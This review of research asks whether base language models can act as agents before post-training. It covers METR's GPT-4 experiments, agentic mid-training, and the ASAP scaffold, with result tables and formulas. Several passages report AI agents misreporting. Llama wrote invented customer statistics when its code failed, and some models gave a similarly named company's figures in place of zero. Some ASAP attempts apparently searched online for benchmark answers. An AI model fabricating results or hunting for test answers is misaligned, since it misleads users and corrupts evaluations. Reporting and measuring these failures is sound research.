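METR put together 195 tasks in 12 families that it expected to be moderately easy for agents of the time. Some involved solving programming puzzles, repairing a misconfigured server, building a small web service, or keeping a process alive while another program tried to shut it down. Others, which made up 61% of the total weight, were questions an agent could answer through research or calculation. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

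The basic scaffold was simple, with only a command line and Python as tools. METR used it with the post-trained versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March and June 2023, and with the base version, for which it added a demonstration of an agent at work to the prompt. METR then gave the June version better scaffolds. The most elaborate one had tools for browsing, editing files and looking at images. At each step the model proposed eight actions, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

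| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base, with a demonstration | Basic | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Basic | 30 ± 6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Most elaborate | 38 ± 6% |

METR calculated that OpenAI's post-training added 26 points, about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR's own improvements added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR concluded that evaluators should tune a model for instruction-following and basic agency before testing it. It also suggested, more tentatively, that once a developer has tuned a model well for agency, further adjustments do not easily bring large gains.

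This is the most direct evidence for the training view from that period. GPT-4's base version was almost certainly record-poor, and it was one of the most capable base models of its time. If base models already had agent ability that a demonstration could bring out, this one should have shown it.

METR lists reasons for caution, however. It spent only "a day or two" on prompting the base model, and says that more work would probably have narrowed the gap. Recent base models' scores also vary considerably with the prompt format and the scaffold. The choice of tasks may also have widened the gap. For some task families, METR first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, a post-trained model, and kept the family only if that agent had some success. This would remove tasks on which both a post-trained agent and the base model would have scored zero.

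The 5% score is suspiciously low. A fifth of the weight came from GPQA, a set of hard science questions that normally come with four options. If METR kept the options, an agent that guessed at random on GPQA and failed everything else would also have scored 5%. GPT-4's base version surely knew enough science to do better than guessing, so many of its attempts probably failed before it gave an answer. Those who believe in latent ability can blame a poor prompt, while those who believe in training can reply that the base model had not learned to finish a task and submit a result.

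METR's advice on testing doesn't settle this disagreement either. In guidelines that accompany the experiment, METR (2024) tells evaluators to do at least basic fine-tuning and then sort the remaining failures into "spurious" and "real". A failure is spurious if a little training data or a better scaffold would fix it on almost any task, such as submitting an answer without checking it or giving up with plenty of budget left. Real failures include forgetting the goal and struggling to use information from earlier in the context.

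METR agrees that models need training in some of these habits, but thinks several are easy to add and provide little evidence about a model's underlying capability. That is quite close to the latent-ability view. METR calls its classification of the failures "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested it.

Base models of 2026, which were probably trained on many more records of agents than earlier ones, sometimes show the habits of trained agents. Qin and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3.5-35B made a valid new edit after a failed test in 32% of cases, compared with 64% for the post-trained version, although the two ran in different scaffolds.

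### How post-trained models differ from one another

If training creates these habits, models of the same size but with different post-training should differ in them. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, looked for such differences by reading 900 records of agents' attempts at office tasks, 30 for each of three models on each of ten tasks. The agents had 29 tools and up to 20 turns to do things like create folders, copy particular lines from a long file, and answer questions from spreadsheets or a database. All three models were post-trained, so the study provides no direct evidence about base models.

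| Model | Parameters | Score on all 19 tasks | Success with four spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Small | 32 billion | 58.5% | 1 of 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 74.6% | 2 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 92.2% | 20 of 30 |

Roig sorts the failures into four types. One is acting before looking. Granite usually guessed a database's table names, though it had a tool to list them. Another is being too helpful. When a task asked about a company that wasn't in the database, the right answer was zero, but Llama and DeepSeek sometimes reported the figures of a company with a similar name.

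Irrelevant data also misled all three models. In one database task, DeepSeek failed 10 times out of 30 because it multiplied order totals by prices from a table it didn't need. The last type of failure is a breakdown in execution. Granite once left the final bracket off a tool call and couldn't correct it in the other 19 turns. When Llama couldn't get its code to run, it wrote a file stating that there were 100 customers with an average age of 35.5, figures it had just introduced as a hypothetical example.

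DeepSeek made mistakes too, but it usually noticed when a result looked implausible, worked out why, and tried again. Roig concludes that the ability to recover from errors predicts success better than getting things right at first. Roig based this judgement on reading the records, not on a statistical analysis, and it doesn't fit every task. On one database task, DeepSeek looked up the table structure first and succeeded in all 30 attempts without making errors it had to fix.

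The size comparison is more convincing. Llama has over twelve times as many parameters as Granite but did barely better with the four spreadsheets. DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture and size as its successor, V3.1, but scored 59.4% on the full set of tasks, 33 points lower. Roig attributes the difference to reinforcement learning during post-training.

That attribution goes a little too far, because DeepSeek also changed V3.1's chat format and continued pretraining its base model on 840 billion more tokens to extend its context, according to the release notes. DeepSeek does credit post-training with the better tool use there, and it may well have been the main cause. But V3 was already a post-trained assistant, so the comparison shows what more agent training adds to such a model. A base model might start with a different level of skill at using tools.

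General post-training evidently doesn't guarantee these habits. *Hell or High Water* (2025), a study of how agents cope when something outside their control fails, found that the agents could not reliably use feedback from their environment or find a backup plan. Some post-training may even do harm. Roig suspects that models substitute a similar company because their developers trained them to be helpful, and a base model might do this less often.

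The same study contains some of the best evidence for the other side. With an added instruction to look at the table structure first, Granite went from 13 of 30 successes on one database task to 30 of 30. On a harder task, a similar hint, plus advice to answer zero for missing companies, raised DeepSeek V3.1 from 53% to 87.5%. Both models could evidently follow the instructions, and had failed because they didn't take those steps unprompted. But whoever wrote the hints had to know which steps were missing, and an agent facing an unfamiliar task needs to check the right things without being told.

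## Whether "untrained" models have already read about agents

When a base model acts as an agent after being shown a demonstration, it may have learned to do so from the demonstration, or the demonstration may have triggered behaviour it had already learned from many similar examples in training. The second explanation has become more plausible because many developers now deliberately include records of agents in pretraining data.

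An example in a prompt can act as a cue, and its effect can depend on how the model's training text was worded. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report by the Russian company Yandex, describes a model whose developers added machine-written answers to its pretraining data. Answers about people's ages always included the date of birth and, for the dead, the date of death. When asked how old the poet Lermontov was, the model gave his age followed by the years of his life. If the prompt first mentioned that Pushkin was born in 1799, the model gave only Lermontov's birth year, although the question still asked for his age. It still gave ages for living people. The developers no longer saw the effect after they reworded the training answers in varied ways.

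Models do not always need training on records of agents to behave like agents, since PaLM did well on ALFWorld when hardly any such records existed. But PaLM's training data included plenty of code and instructions. A stricter test needs a model trained on no relevant text.

### A model with nothing to recall

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes something close to a model that has never read about agents. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Digital computers and programming languages did not exist then.

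The researchers tested talkie and smaller models of the same kind on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem describes a function, and automatic tests check the model's code. The prompt also contained randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. This standard is lenient, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a problem 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100).

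For comparison, they trained a matching series of models with the same architecture on modern web text, which includes code. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than the modern models, but they improved slowly and steadily with size. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a function in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoder. The model copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

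Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, since the model changed the one character that mattered. But over 100 attempts, a model that mostly copies and occasionally alters something will sometimes make the right change by chance, so a single case is weak evidence.

The comparison with the modern twin also exaggerates how much reading code helps. Talkie did worse than its twin on ordinary knowledge tests, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that badly scanned pages and a different mix of subjects account for some of the rest. Talkie may therefore have trouble with Python partly because it is a weaker model in general.

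Talkie is still the cleanest control available. A filter for agent records in modern web text has to recognise every one, and will probably miss some. A cutoff date excludes the whole subject, provided the documents are dated correctly. Some later text did get into talkie's training data, because talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws he had signed. It seems unlikely that much Python got in the same way.

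However, writing a short function is not tool use. The model writes one piece of text and stops, without having to decide whether to call a tool, read an unexpected result, or recover from a mistake ten steps earlier. Talkie learned a little of an entirely new notation from examples, which the cueing explanation alone would not predict. Its results also show how little a model of this size can do with examples when it has no relevant background. For tool use, a training cutoff in about 2021 would be more informative, because the data would include code, manuals and terminal sessions but almost no records of language-model agents. PaLM and GPT-4's base version roughly fit this description, and they gave opposite results.

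### What developers now put in

Few recent base models are like that. Su and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, included synthetic agent trajectories in its mid-training. Yandex did something similar with the base model it released in November 2026. Its developers had found that records of reasoning alone were not enough for strong agent performance, and that adding tool interactions during pretraining improved the results of later training. Someone who gets this model to call tools by showing it two examples could easily conclude that it learned to do so from the prompt.

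Su and colleagues, for example, did their extra training in two stages. The first used about 200 billion tokens, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and the second used about 100 billion, with documents of up to 128,000. Much of the text contains no tool results. Software collects facts about a subject such as Paris, and a language model turns them into a puzzle that would take several searches to solve. A model then writes a plan and the first tool call, but nobody runs the call, which makes the data cheap to produce in bulk. About half of these plans were faulty, but after another model filtered them, 82% of the remaining plans were sound.

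They made the other kind of data from old trajectories, including failed ones. At each step, a model wrote several alternatives to what the agent had done. Software shuffled these together with the original step, then added a sentence choosing the original and the tool's real response. Each document ended with a statement of whether the attempt had succeeded. Training on such text gives a model examples of weighing possible next steps as well as taking them.

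Singhal and colleagues describe NVIDIA's recipe, which relies much more on natural text. The largest part of the mix, 41%, is proposed code changes from GitHub with the discussion around them. Whole code repositories make up 20%, and another 20% repeats ordinary pretraining data so that the model doesn't forget it. The agent trajectories come from more than ten scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code.

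### How much the agent records add

Both teams measured the effect only after fine-tuning the models as agents. Their results therefore show whether agent records contribute anything that fine-tuning doesn't, but not how well a base model would do from examples in a prompt.

Su and colleagues trained a version of the Qwen3 base model on 300 billion more tokens, including agent data, then fine-tuned both it and the original on each of three datasets. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, the extra training raised the scores from 26.9% to 31.4%, from 28.6% to 39.9% and from 24.5% to 38.8%. The gains on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, were between 1.0 and 5.8 points, where one point is about one of the test's 103 questions. Averaged over several tests, with three attempts at each question, the score rose from 54.2% to 62.2%, and nearly half of that gain came from the first 15 billion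 tokens. The study didn't include a version of Qwen3 trained on 300 billion tokens of other text, so the agent data may not account for all of the gains.

NVIDIA's comparison is better in this respect. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained two copies of a base model on 100 billion tokens each, one with agent records in the mix and one without. They then fine-tuned both copies, and the original model, on the same 100 billion tokens of agent-focused data. In the table below, SWE-bench Multilingual covers software faults in a wider range of programming languages, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. The first column gives the SWE-bench Verified score with one scaffold, OpenHands, and the last gives the average over six scaffolds, including OpenHands.

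| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Verified, six scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 48.1% |
| Without agent records | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% | 49.9% |
| With agent records | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% | 59.8% |

The agent records added 3 points in OpenHands but about 10 points on average across the six scaffolds. Without any mid-training, the fine-tuned model scored 59.7% in OpenHands and 42.1% in Codex. With agent records in mid-training, it scored 63.5% and 61.1%. The model seems to have learned more from the records about coping with many formats than about repairing software. Singhal and colleagues note that they did not try records from a single scaffold, so they can't tell whether the variety mattered.

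A longer run, on 500 billion tokens and starting from a slightly different version of the model, raised SWE-bench Verified from 60.7% to 64.5% and Multilingual from 55.8% to 62.8%, but Terminal-Bench only from 22.6% to 23.6%. On a larger NVIDIA model, mid-training raised the score on DeepSWE, a set of long and difficult programming tasks, from 11.7% to 15.7%, while two of the model's other scores fell slightly. Each comparison comes from a single run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

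*Youtu-LLM* reports a similar comparison for a 2-billion-parameter model. After the same post-training, the version with agentic mid-training solved 17.7% of SWE-bench Verified, and the version without it solved 12.4%. On a test of function calling, the version with agentic mid-training did slightly worse (58.0% against 59.3%). Apparently post-training was enough to teach the model to make tool calls, and the earlier agent records helped mainly with longer tasks.

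### Memorised answers

Contamination usually means that the training data contained the test's answers. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable to this because its bugs come from public projects whose fixes have been online for years. A base model could score well by reproducing memorized fixes, even if its training data contained no records of agents.

Developers try to keep benchmark material out of training data. NVIDIA removed text that overlapped with SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, as well as trajectories in which the agent had found the solution in a project's history or on the internet. Such filters can miss reworded copies.

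*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, checked for memorised repairs by showing a model the first 40% of a passage from a correct code change and comparing its continuation with the real one. Three Claude models had memorised parts of the projects in the benchmark, but they reproduced the benchmark's repairs no more often than they reproduced other code of the same age. Models that had memorised at least ten of the projects were not measurably more successful on those projects than on the rest.

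This is mildly reassuring, but nearly all the benchmark's tasks were older than the models' training data, so there was no group of unexposed tasks for comparison, and the Claude models are post-trained. Memorised answers also matter less when researchers compare two versions of one model that have read mostly the same text, because they should inflate both scores by similar amounts.

### The test that would settle it

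To separate recall from learning, researchers would need two base models that differ only in whether their training data includes agent records. The models would be the same size and train on the same number of tokens, with ordinary text of the same document lengths replacing the agent records in one model's data. Researchers would then test both models on the same tasks, with and without the same demonstrations. If demonstrations helped both models about equally, the ability to use them would not depend on having read agent records. If they helped only the model trained on those records, recall would be the better explanation. No published study appears to do all of this, but three come close.

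*Youtu-LLM* tests base models on short questions from APTBench, which turns records of agents into multiple-choice questions and missing commands that a base model can answer after a few examples. Before any post-training, the model averaged 20.4% on questions about setting up a software environment, while a version also trained on coding trajectories averaged 39.3%. On questions about repairing faults, the versions trained on trajectories were very good at handling tools. But every model in the comparison, with or without trajectories, scored between about 24 and 29% at finding the faulty code and recognising a correct repair. The model evidently learned from the agent records what agents tend to do next, but its understanding of the code improved little. Since the questions come from agent records, the test also favours a model that has read many such records.

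In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the form of agent data while keeping the amount the same. They trained the base model Qwen3-14B on another 40 billion tokens, a quarter of them made from agent trajectories. One version was trained on the raw trajectories, and others on exercises built from them, such as working out what a file contained after a series of edits. With examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the version trained on the file exercises chose tools and filled in their arguments better than the version trained on raw trajectories.

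After identical fine-tuning, the model without mid-training scored 42.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The version mid-trained on raw trajectories scored 53.6%, one trained on questions about the files, web pages and program output in the trajectories scored 52.1%, and one trained only on trajectories of web searches scored 50.3%. These results are hard to explain as recall of a format, because web searches look little like software repair. However, every mid-trained version was also trained on 30 billion tokens of code, books and other text, and on much longer documents than the original model had been. Peng and colleagues did not include a version with only this additional training in the comparison, and it may account for a good part of the gain.

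Only Qin and colleagues tested checkpoints on whole tasks without fine-tuning them. Their in-house model's score more than doubled in the training stage that introduced agent records, and their breakdown of the attempts helps to explain why. The model had already learned to call tools in the previous stage, when the developers added question-and-answer and instruction data but no agent records, and valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%. Yet at the end of that stage, only 36% of attempts produced a code change that could be applied. After the stage with agent records, 64% did, and the model got stuck repeating commands much less often. So the model didn't need agent records to learn the format, at least with a few opening steps to copy, but it may have learned from them to keep working until it had changed something.

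The longer training documents in the same stage could also have had this effect, although the researchers extended the earlier checkpoint's context so that it could read the long prompts. In the next two stages, the developers lengthened the documents from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 and then 256,000 and kept training on agent records, and the score rose only from 27.30% to 30.65%. Lengthening the documents beyond 32,000 tokens therefore made little difference, but the first increase may have mattered more.

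Qin and colleagues also removed the opening steps from the prompt on a sample of 100 tasks. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B solved 24% of them, compared with 33% when it had three steps to continue from. MiMo-V2.5, another recent base model, solved 28% without the steps and 42% with them. These models can evidently do a good deal of what agents do without seeing an example in the prompt. The researchers ran this comparison only on finished models. Running it on their own checkpoints from before and after training on the agent records would have shown whether the opening steps help a model that has never read about agents.

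## Whether a base model can carry out a whole task

In October 2025, Qin and colleagues wrote in the APTBench paper that it was "not feasible" to test base models on whole agent tasks. They argued that base models struggle with complex instructions and long exchanges, and that existing agent tests assume a model that can handle both. A year later, eight of the paper's nine authors published a way to run whole tasks on base models, called ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation). With it, base models solved up to 39% of SWE-bench Verified.

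Better base models can't be the only reason they changed their minds, because two of the six public models they tested, Qwen3-30B and GLM-4.5, came out before the APTBench paper and solved 7% and 16% of the tasks in one of the scaffolds. Someone with a suitable scaffold could have run the test in 2025.

Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA got a very different result in the same month. They gave six base models only the task statement, and five of them solved none of SWE-bench Verified. Those five included the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose post-trained version solves 80.6%. The sixth, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B, solved 20.2%.

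### What breaks in a standard scaffold

Yu and colleagues had to get base models to work in a standard chat-based agent scaffold for another experiment, and they describe the difficulties in unusual detail. They put a small program between the scaffold and the model. The program turned each request into a plain transcript with labelled speakers, ending with the label for an assistant's tool call. The model continued the transcript, and the program converted the continuation into the format the scaffold required.

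For one model, 47.9% of the continuations were ordinary prose instead of a tool call. More than half of these then invented a tool result or a message from the user. The researchers then added a line telling the model to edit the code now. Of the outputs that still failed, 79% repeated that line as another system message. When the line came after the label instead of before it, only 12% of outputs contained a usable call.

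Writing the first characters of the call for the model helped more, since prose would then no longer be a natural continuation. In a trial on eight tasks, this raised the share of usable calls from 27% to 50%, and the share of outputs that edited the code from 10% to 27%. A limit of 512 tokens had also been cutting off 95% of outputs mid-command, and doubling it raised the share of usable calls from 68% to 80%. Asking for a short plan before each call made things worse.

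These are failures of form, and the same models did much better when they started near the end of a task. Yu and colleagues took 98 successful records of post-trained agents on SWE-bench Verified and cut each one off just before the step that first made the tests pass. The base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro then had three steps to finish the repair, and it succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 68% of the records. This is far easier than the full task, because the other agent had already found the fault and perhaps written part of the repair. But if a model can do this, an inability to write repairs doesn't explain a score of zero on the full task.

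### How ASAP adapts the scaffold

ASAP gives the base model a plain document to continue instead of a chat. The document opens with three steps of another agent's attempt at the same task. The researchers collected attempts by three post-trained models (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7) and chose one at random for each task. Every base model gets the same opening for a given task. The researchers stopped at three steps because some longer openings gave away part of the repair.

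At each step, the model writes its thoughts and one command, with a limit of 2,048 tokens for both. The scaffold runs whatever is between the two tags (short labels in angle brackets) that mark the command.

An attempt ends when the model writes a tag to submit its work, when it has used 30 steps, or when it is stuck in a loop. Some base models submit before they have changed any file, so the scaffold refuses the first empty submission and adds a hint that at least one source file needs editing. If the model repeats a command without making progress, the scaffold skips the repeat and suggests trying something else. A second empty submission or a second unproductive repeat ends the attempt. The hints never specify what to edit.

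Thirty steps is not many for software repair. Singhal and colleagues allowed their fine-tuned agents 200 turns on the same benchmark. Base models might do better under ASAP with more steps, although a model that tends to repeat the same actions would waste many of them.

### What the base models scored

Qin and colleagues tested six public base models on three benchmarks, with eight attempts at every task. They ran SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, both adapted as just described. BrowseComp-Plus is a test of web research. The table gives the average success rate of a single attempt, except in the last column.

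| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-agent, at least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1% | 4.7% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 4.0% | 13.8% | 17.4% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 19.7% | 16.0% | 23.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 33.0% | 19.8% | 20.5% | 46.6% |
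| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% | 56.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 37.5% | 25.8% | 29.4% | 59.4% |

The last column is pass@8. To estimate pass@k from n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded, the researchers used the standard formula:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts failed. The researchers average the result over all tasks. When n and k are both 8, a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeded.

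MiMo-V2.5 made eight independent attempts at each of 500 tasks. It succeeded in 37.7% of attempts and solved 59.4% of the tasks at least once. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 98% of them at least once at that success rate. It solved 82 tasks every time and 203 never. The two weakest models had no task that they solved on every attempt, so their successes depended more on luck.

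Most of these models were probably trained on agent records. GLM-4.5 was, according to its developers, and base models released in 2026 usually have some in their training data. Such data doesn't guarantee a good score, since GLM-4.5 did worse at software repair than Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model. The best evidence on a model trained on few or no agent records still comes from the team's own model, which solved 10.15% of the tasks before its developers added any agent records.

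ASAP was also good at telling apart checkpoints from that model's training run, including two that conventional tests scored almost the same. Over the last third of the third stage, the model's ASAP score rose from 22.95% to 27.30%, while its average on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by only 0.09 points. In the second stage, its ASAP score rose by 0.73 points and its conventional average by 2.31, probably because that stage's data included question-and-answer text much like the conventional tests. A point on ASAP isn't equivalent to a point on the conventional average, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

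The models did not get these scores by looking up the real repairs online. Qin and colleagues searched the commands in 24,000 attempts and found 17 in which the model seemed to be looking for a solution. Even if all 17 succeeded because the model found one, excluding them would not lower any model's score by more than 0.23 points.

### How much of this the scaffold supplies

To test how much layout matters, the researchers tried four formats on 100 of the tasks, with three attempts at each. JSON is the structured data format that many modern scaffolds use for tool calls. Markdown is a light markup with headings and lists, common on programming sites, and XML is the tag style ASAP uses for commands.

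| Format | Qwen3.5-35B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Markdown | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| XML | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Markdown for thoughts, XML for commands | 33.0% | 42.0% |

Qwen3.5-35B did almost eight times as well in the best format as in JSON, with the same weights and tasks. A tester who used only JSON would have concluded that it could hardly act as an agent.

The opening steps matter less, but still a good deal. Without them, the two models solved 24% and 28%, and adding one step raised these figures to 27.7% and 32%. The choice of opening steps made little difference. When Qin and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash write a new set, no score changed by more than three points.

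It is less clear whether the openings help by showing the model the layout or by leading it to the faulty file. Openings from a different task would separate the two effects, but the researchers varied only the openings' length and author. They also did not ablate the two hints, which could matter for a model that tends to submit nothing.

The scaffold also often ends the attempt. Qwen3.5-35B submitted its work in only 20.6% of attempts but solved the task in 34.2%, so in at least about two-fifths of its successful attempts, it never submitted, and the scaffold stopped it and graded the files as they were. Many tests count an attempt as a failure unless the agent submits an answer, which may have contributed to the 5% that METR recorded for GPT-4's base version.

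From the fourth step on, the model chooses every command, writes every edit and decides what to test, and nobody corrects its code. The scores without an opening are the best guide to what these two models can do with little help. Without an opening, Qwen3.5-35B solved 24% of 100 tasks in ASAP's format and 20.2% in Yu and colleagues' test, so the two teams roughly agree about the one model they both tested. Their overall results seem to conflict because Yu and colleagues' other five models couldn't get started, and nobody appears to have tested those five with ASAP. Yu and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.5-35B was more familiar than the others with text laid out like an agent's work.

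### A score for a model and its scaffold

ASAP measures the combination of model and scaffold rather than the base model alone, since the layout can change a score eightfold. Ordinary tests of post-trained agents also measure the combination, and the scaffold sometimes has a surprisingly large effect on their scores.

In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight post-trained models that operate a desktop computer from screenshots, using 55 tasks and 126 versions of the scaffold. In one comparison, they changed only how the model expresses its clicks and keystrokes. One version had a single tool for all actions and gave screen positions on a scale from 0 to 999. The other had a separate tool for each action and gave positions in pixels. Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 81.6 out of 100 with the single tool and 28.9 with the separate tools, while Kimi K3 scored 32.7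 and 87.7. The two models' ranking therefore depended on which scaffold was used.

Some models are much less sensitive. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged between 84 and 94 in about four-fifths of the 126 versions. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on data from several scaffolds, its average over all versions rose from 63.2 to 68.3. An ability may well carry over from one scaffold to another because of training, though the fine-tuning data could also have improved the model in other ways.

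Base models' scores under ASAP depend partly on the model and partly on the scaffold. The six models ranked similarly in SWE-agent and OpenHands (a rank correlation of about 0.89), but the top two changed places, and Qwen3.5-9B gained 11 points from the change of scaffold. The scores also depend on the post-trained model that wrote the openings. These influences don't matter much when comparing checkpoints of one model in the same scaffold, but the 37.7% reported for a base model is specifically MiMo-V2.5's score with this layout, these openings and 30 steps.

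### What post-training changes

Qin and colleagues compared two of the base models with their post-trained versions. The base models used ASAP, and the post-trained ones used the original SWE-agent.

| Share of attempts | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Made a valid edit | 70.0% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 96.3% |
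| Ran tests | 85.9% | 96.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
| Submitted the work | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |
| Ended with nothing changed | 22.6% | 13.0% | 34.7% | 1.6% |

The base models usually explored the environment, made an edit and ran tests. They were much worse at trying again after a failed test and at recognising that they had finished. According to the training view, pretraining doesn't teach these last two habits.

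The size of the gap is uncertain because the scaffolds differ. Post-trained Qwen3.5-35B solved 49.4% here, but Yu and colleagues list 69.2% for it on the same benchmark. The base version is 15 points behind the first figure and 35 behind the second.

Two base models with similar scores can also have different weaknesses. In an analysis of 300 attempts by each, Qwen3.5-35B made changes more often, but only 43.6% of its non-empty repairs were correct. It often changed the wrong part of the program or changed too much. MiMo-V2.5 got 63.3% of its repairs right, but in a third of its attempts it never changed anything, often after long or repetitive exploration.

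Qin and colleagues then gave four of the base models the same light fine-tuning, on 70,000 examples, and ran them in SWE-agent.

| Model | Base with ASAP, one attempt | Base with ASAP, eight attempts | Fine-tuned, one attempt | Fine-tuned, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 18.7% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 24.2% | 19.6% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 46.6% | 24.6% | 37.6% |
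| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 37.5% | 53.2% |

Fine-tuning raised the two Qwen3.5 models only about three points above their scores with ASAP, as the latent-ability view would predict. The other two models more than doubled their scores. They also solved more tasks in three attempts after fine-tuning than in eight attempts before it, so the training did more than make occasional successes reliable, though it may only have drawn out ability that ASAP's prompt could not. Neither view of agent ability fits all four models, most likely because the Qwen3.5 models had already had more of this kind of training before their release as base models. The researchers did not try to maximize scores from fine-tuning, so a better training method might have widened the gap for all four models.

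### How errors build up over a long run

A model whose tool calls are valid 98% of the time would still fail most 50-turn tasks if the scaffold gave up at the first invalid call. With one call per turn, the chance that all 50 are valid is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

Like the earlier 30-step example, this treats the turns as independent, with the same chance p of a valid call at each. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes it as the "textbook picture". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it round to find H, the number of turns after which the chance of a clean run has fallen to s:

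```
p^H = s,  so  H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

If 98% of a model's calls are valid, the chance of a run with no invalid call drops below one half at turn 35. At 99%, this happens at turn 69, so one more percentage point roughly doubles the length of task the model can manage. The same calculation shows why early checkpoints struggle in a standard scaffold. After its first training stage, 80% of the calls from the team's own model were valid, which gives a 0.1% chance of completing 30 turns without an invalid call. After the second stage, the rate was 97% and the chance was 41%.

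Few scaffolds are that strict, and retries can greatly reduce the failure rate. If the scaffold allows three tries at each turn and the tries are independent, the chance that all three are invalid and the turn fails is 0.02^3, or 8 in a million. But a model that has misunderstood the format will probably make the same mistake again. In the worst case, the second and third tries always fail when the first one does, and the chance of a failed turn stays at 2%.

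Zhao and colleagues tested models with a scaffold that sent the same request up to three times, with no information about what was wrong. Kimi K3 failed all three tries at some point in 34% of its runs, more often than not at the first decision. In one run, Qwen3.8 Flash Next had to click on a point but put each coordinate in square brackets, which the tool did not accept. It made the same mistake on all three tries, and the run ended with a score of zero before anything had happened on the screen.

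The researchers then added the rejected call and an error message to each new request. In 98.7% of the cases where Qwen3.8's first response was invalid, it now produced a valid one within the three tries. On the task it had failed because of the brackets, it made another formatting mistake, corrected it after the error message, and completed the task.

| What happens after an invalid call | Chance of getting through 50 turns at 98% validity |
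|---|---|
| The run ends | 36% |
| Three tries, always with the same mistake | 36% |
| Three tries with an error message, 98.7% corrected | 98.7% |
| Three independent tries | 99.96% |

The 98.7% correction rate comes from a post-trained model, which has learned to act on messages. A base model may treat an error message as more text to continue, as when Yu and colleagues' model copied its instruction back. Error messages formatted as ordinary terminal output might work better, since a base model was trained on many of those.

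Scaffolds can also let the run continue and count the invalid call as a wasted turn. In *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), a small vision-language model made at least one formatting error in 1,351 of 1,503 runs and later returned to valid calls in all 1,351. ASAP also doesn't end an attempt over a single invalid call. This helps explain how its models make any progress, but it also means that invalid calls can't account for most of their failures, as the second-stage results of the team's own model show.

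Post-trained models can also fail a task after getting the format right. Qwen3.8 still scored zero in 38% of the runs in which it corrected an invalid call. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) studied agents whose tools sometimes returned errors. In almost half of the failed runs, the agent kept calling tools intensively after the first error and never recovered.

Past mistakes can also make new ones more likely, which the textbook calculation leaves out. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but more than half of its runs contained an error by turn 15. When the researchers put more errors into the earlier answers, the models did worse at turn 100, and larger models were no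 less affected. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were not affected by the earlier errors.

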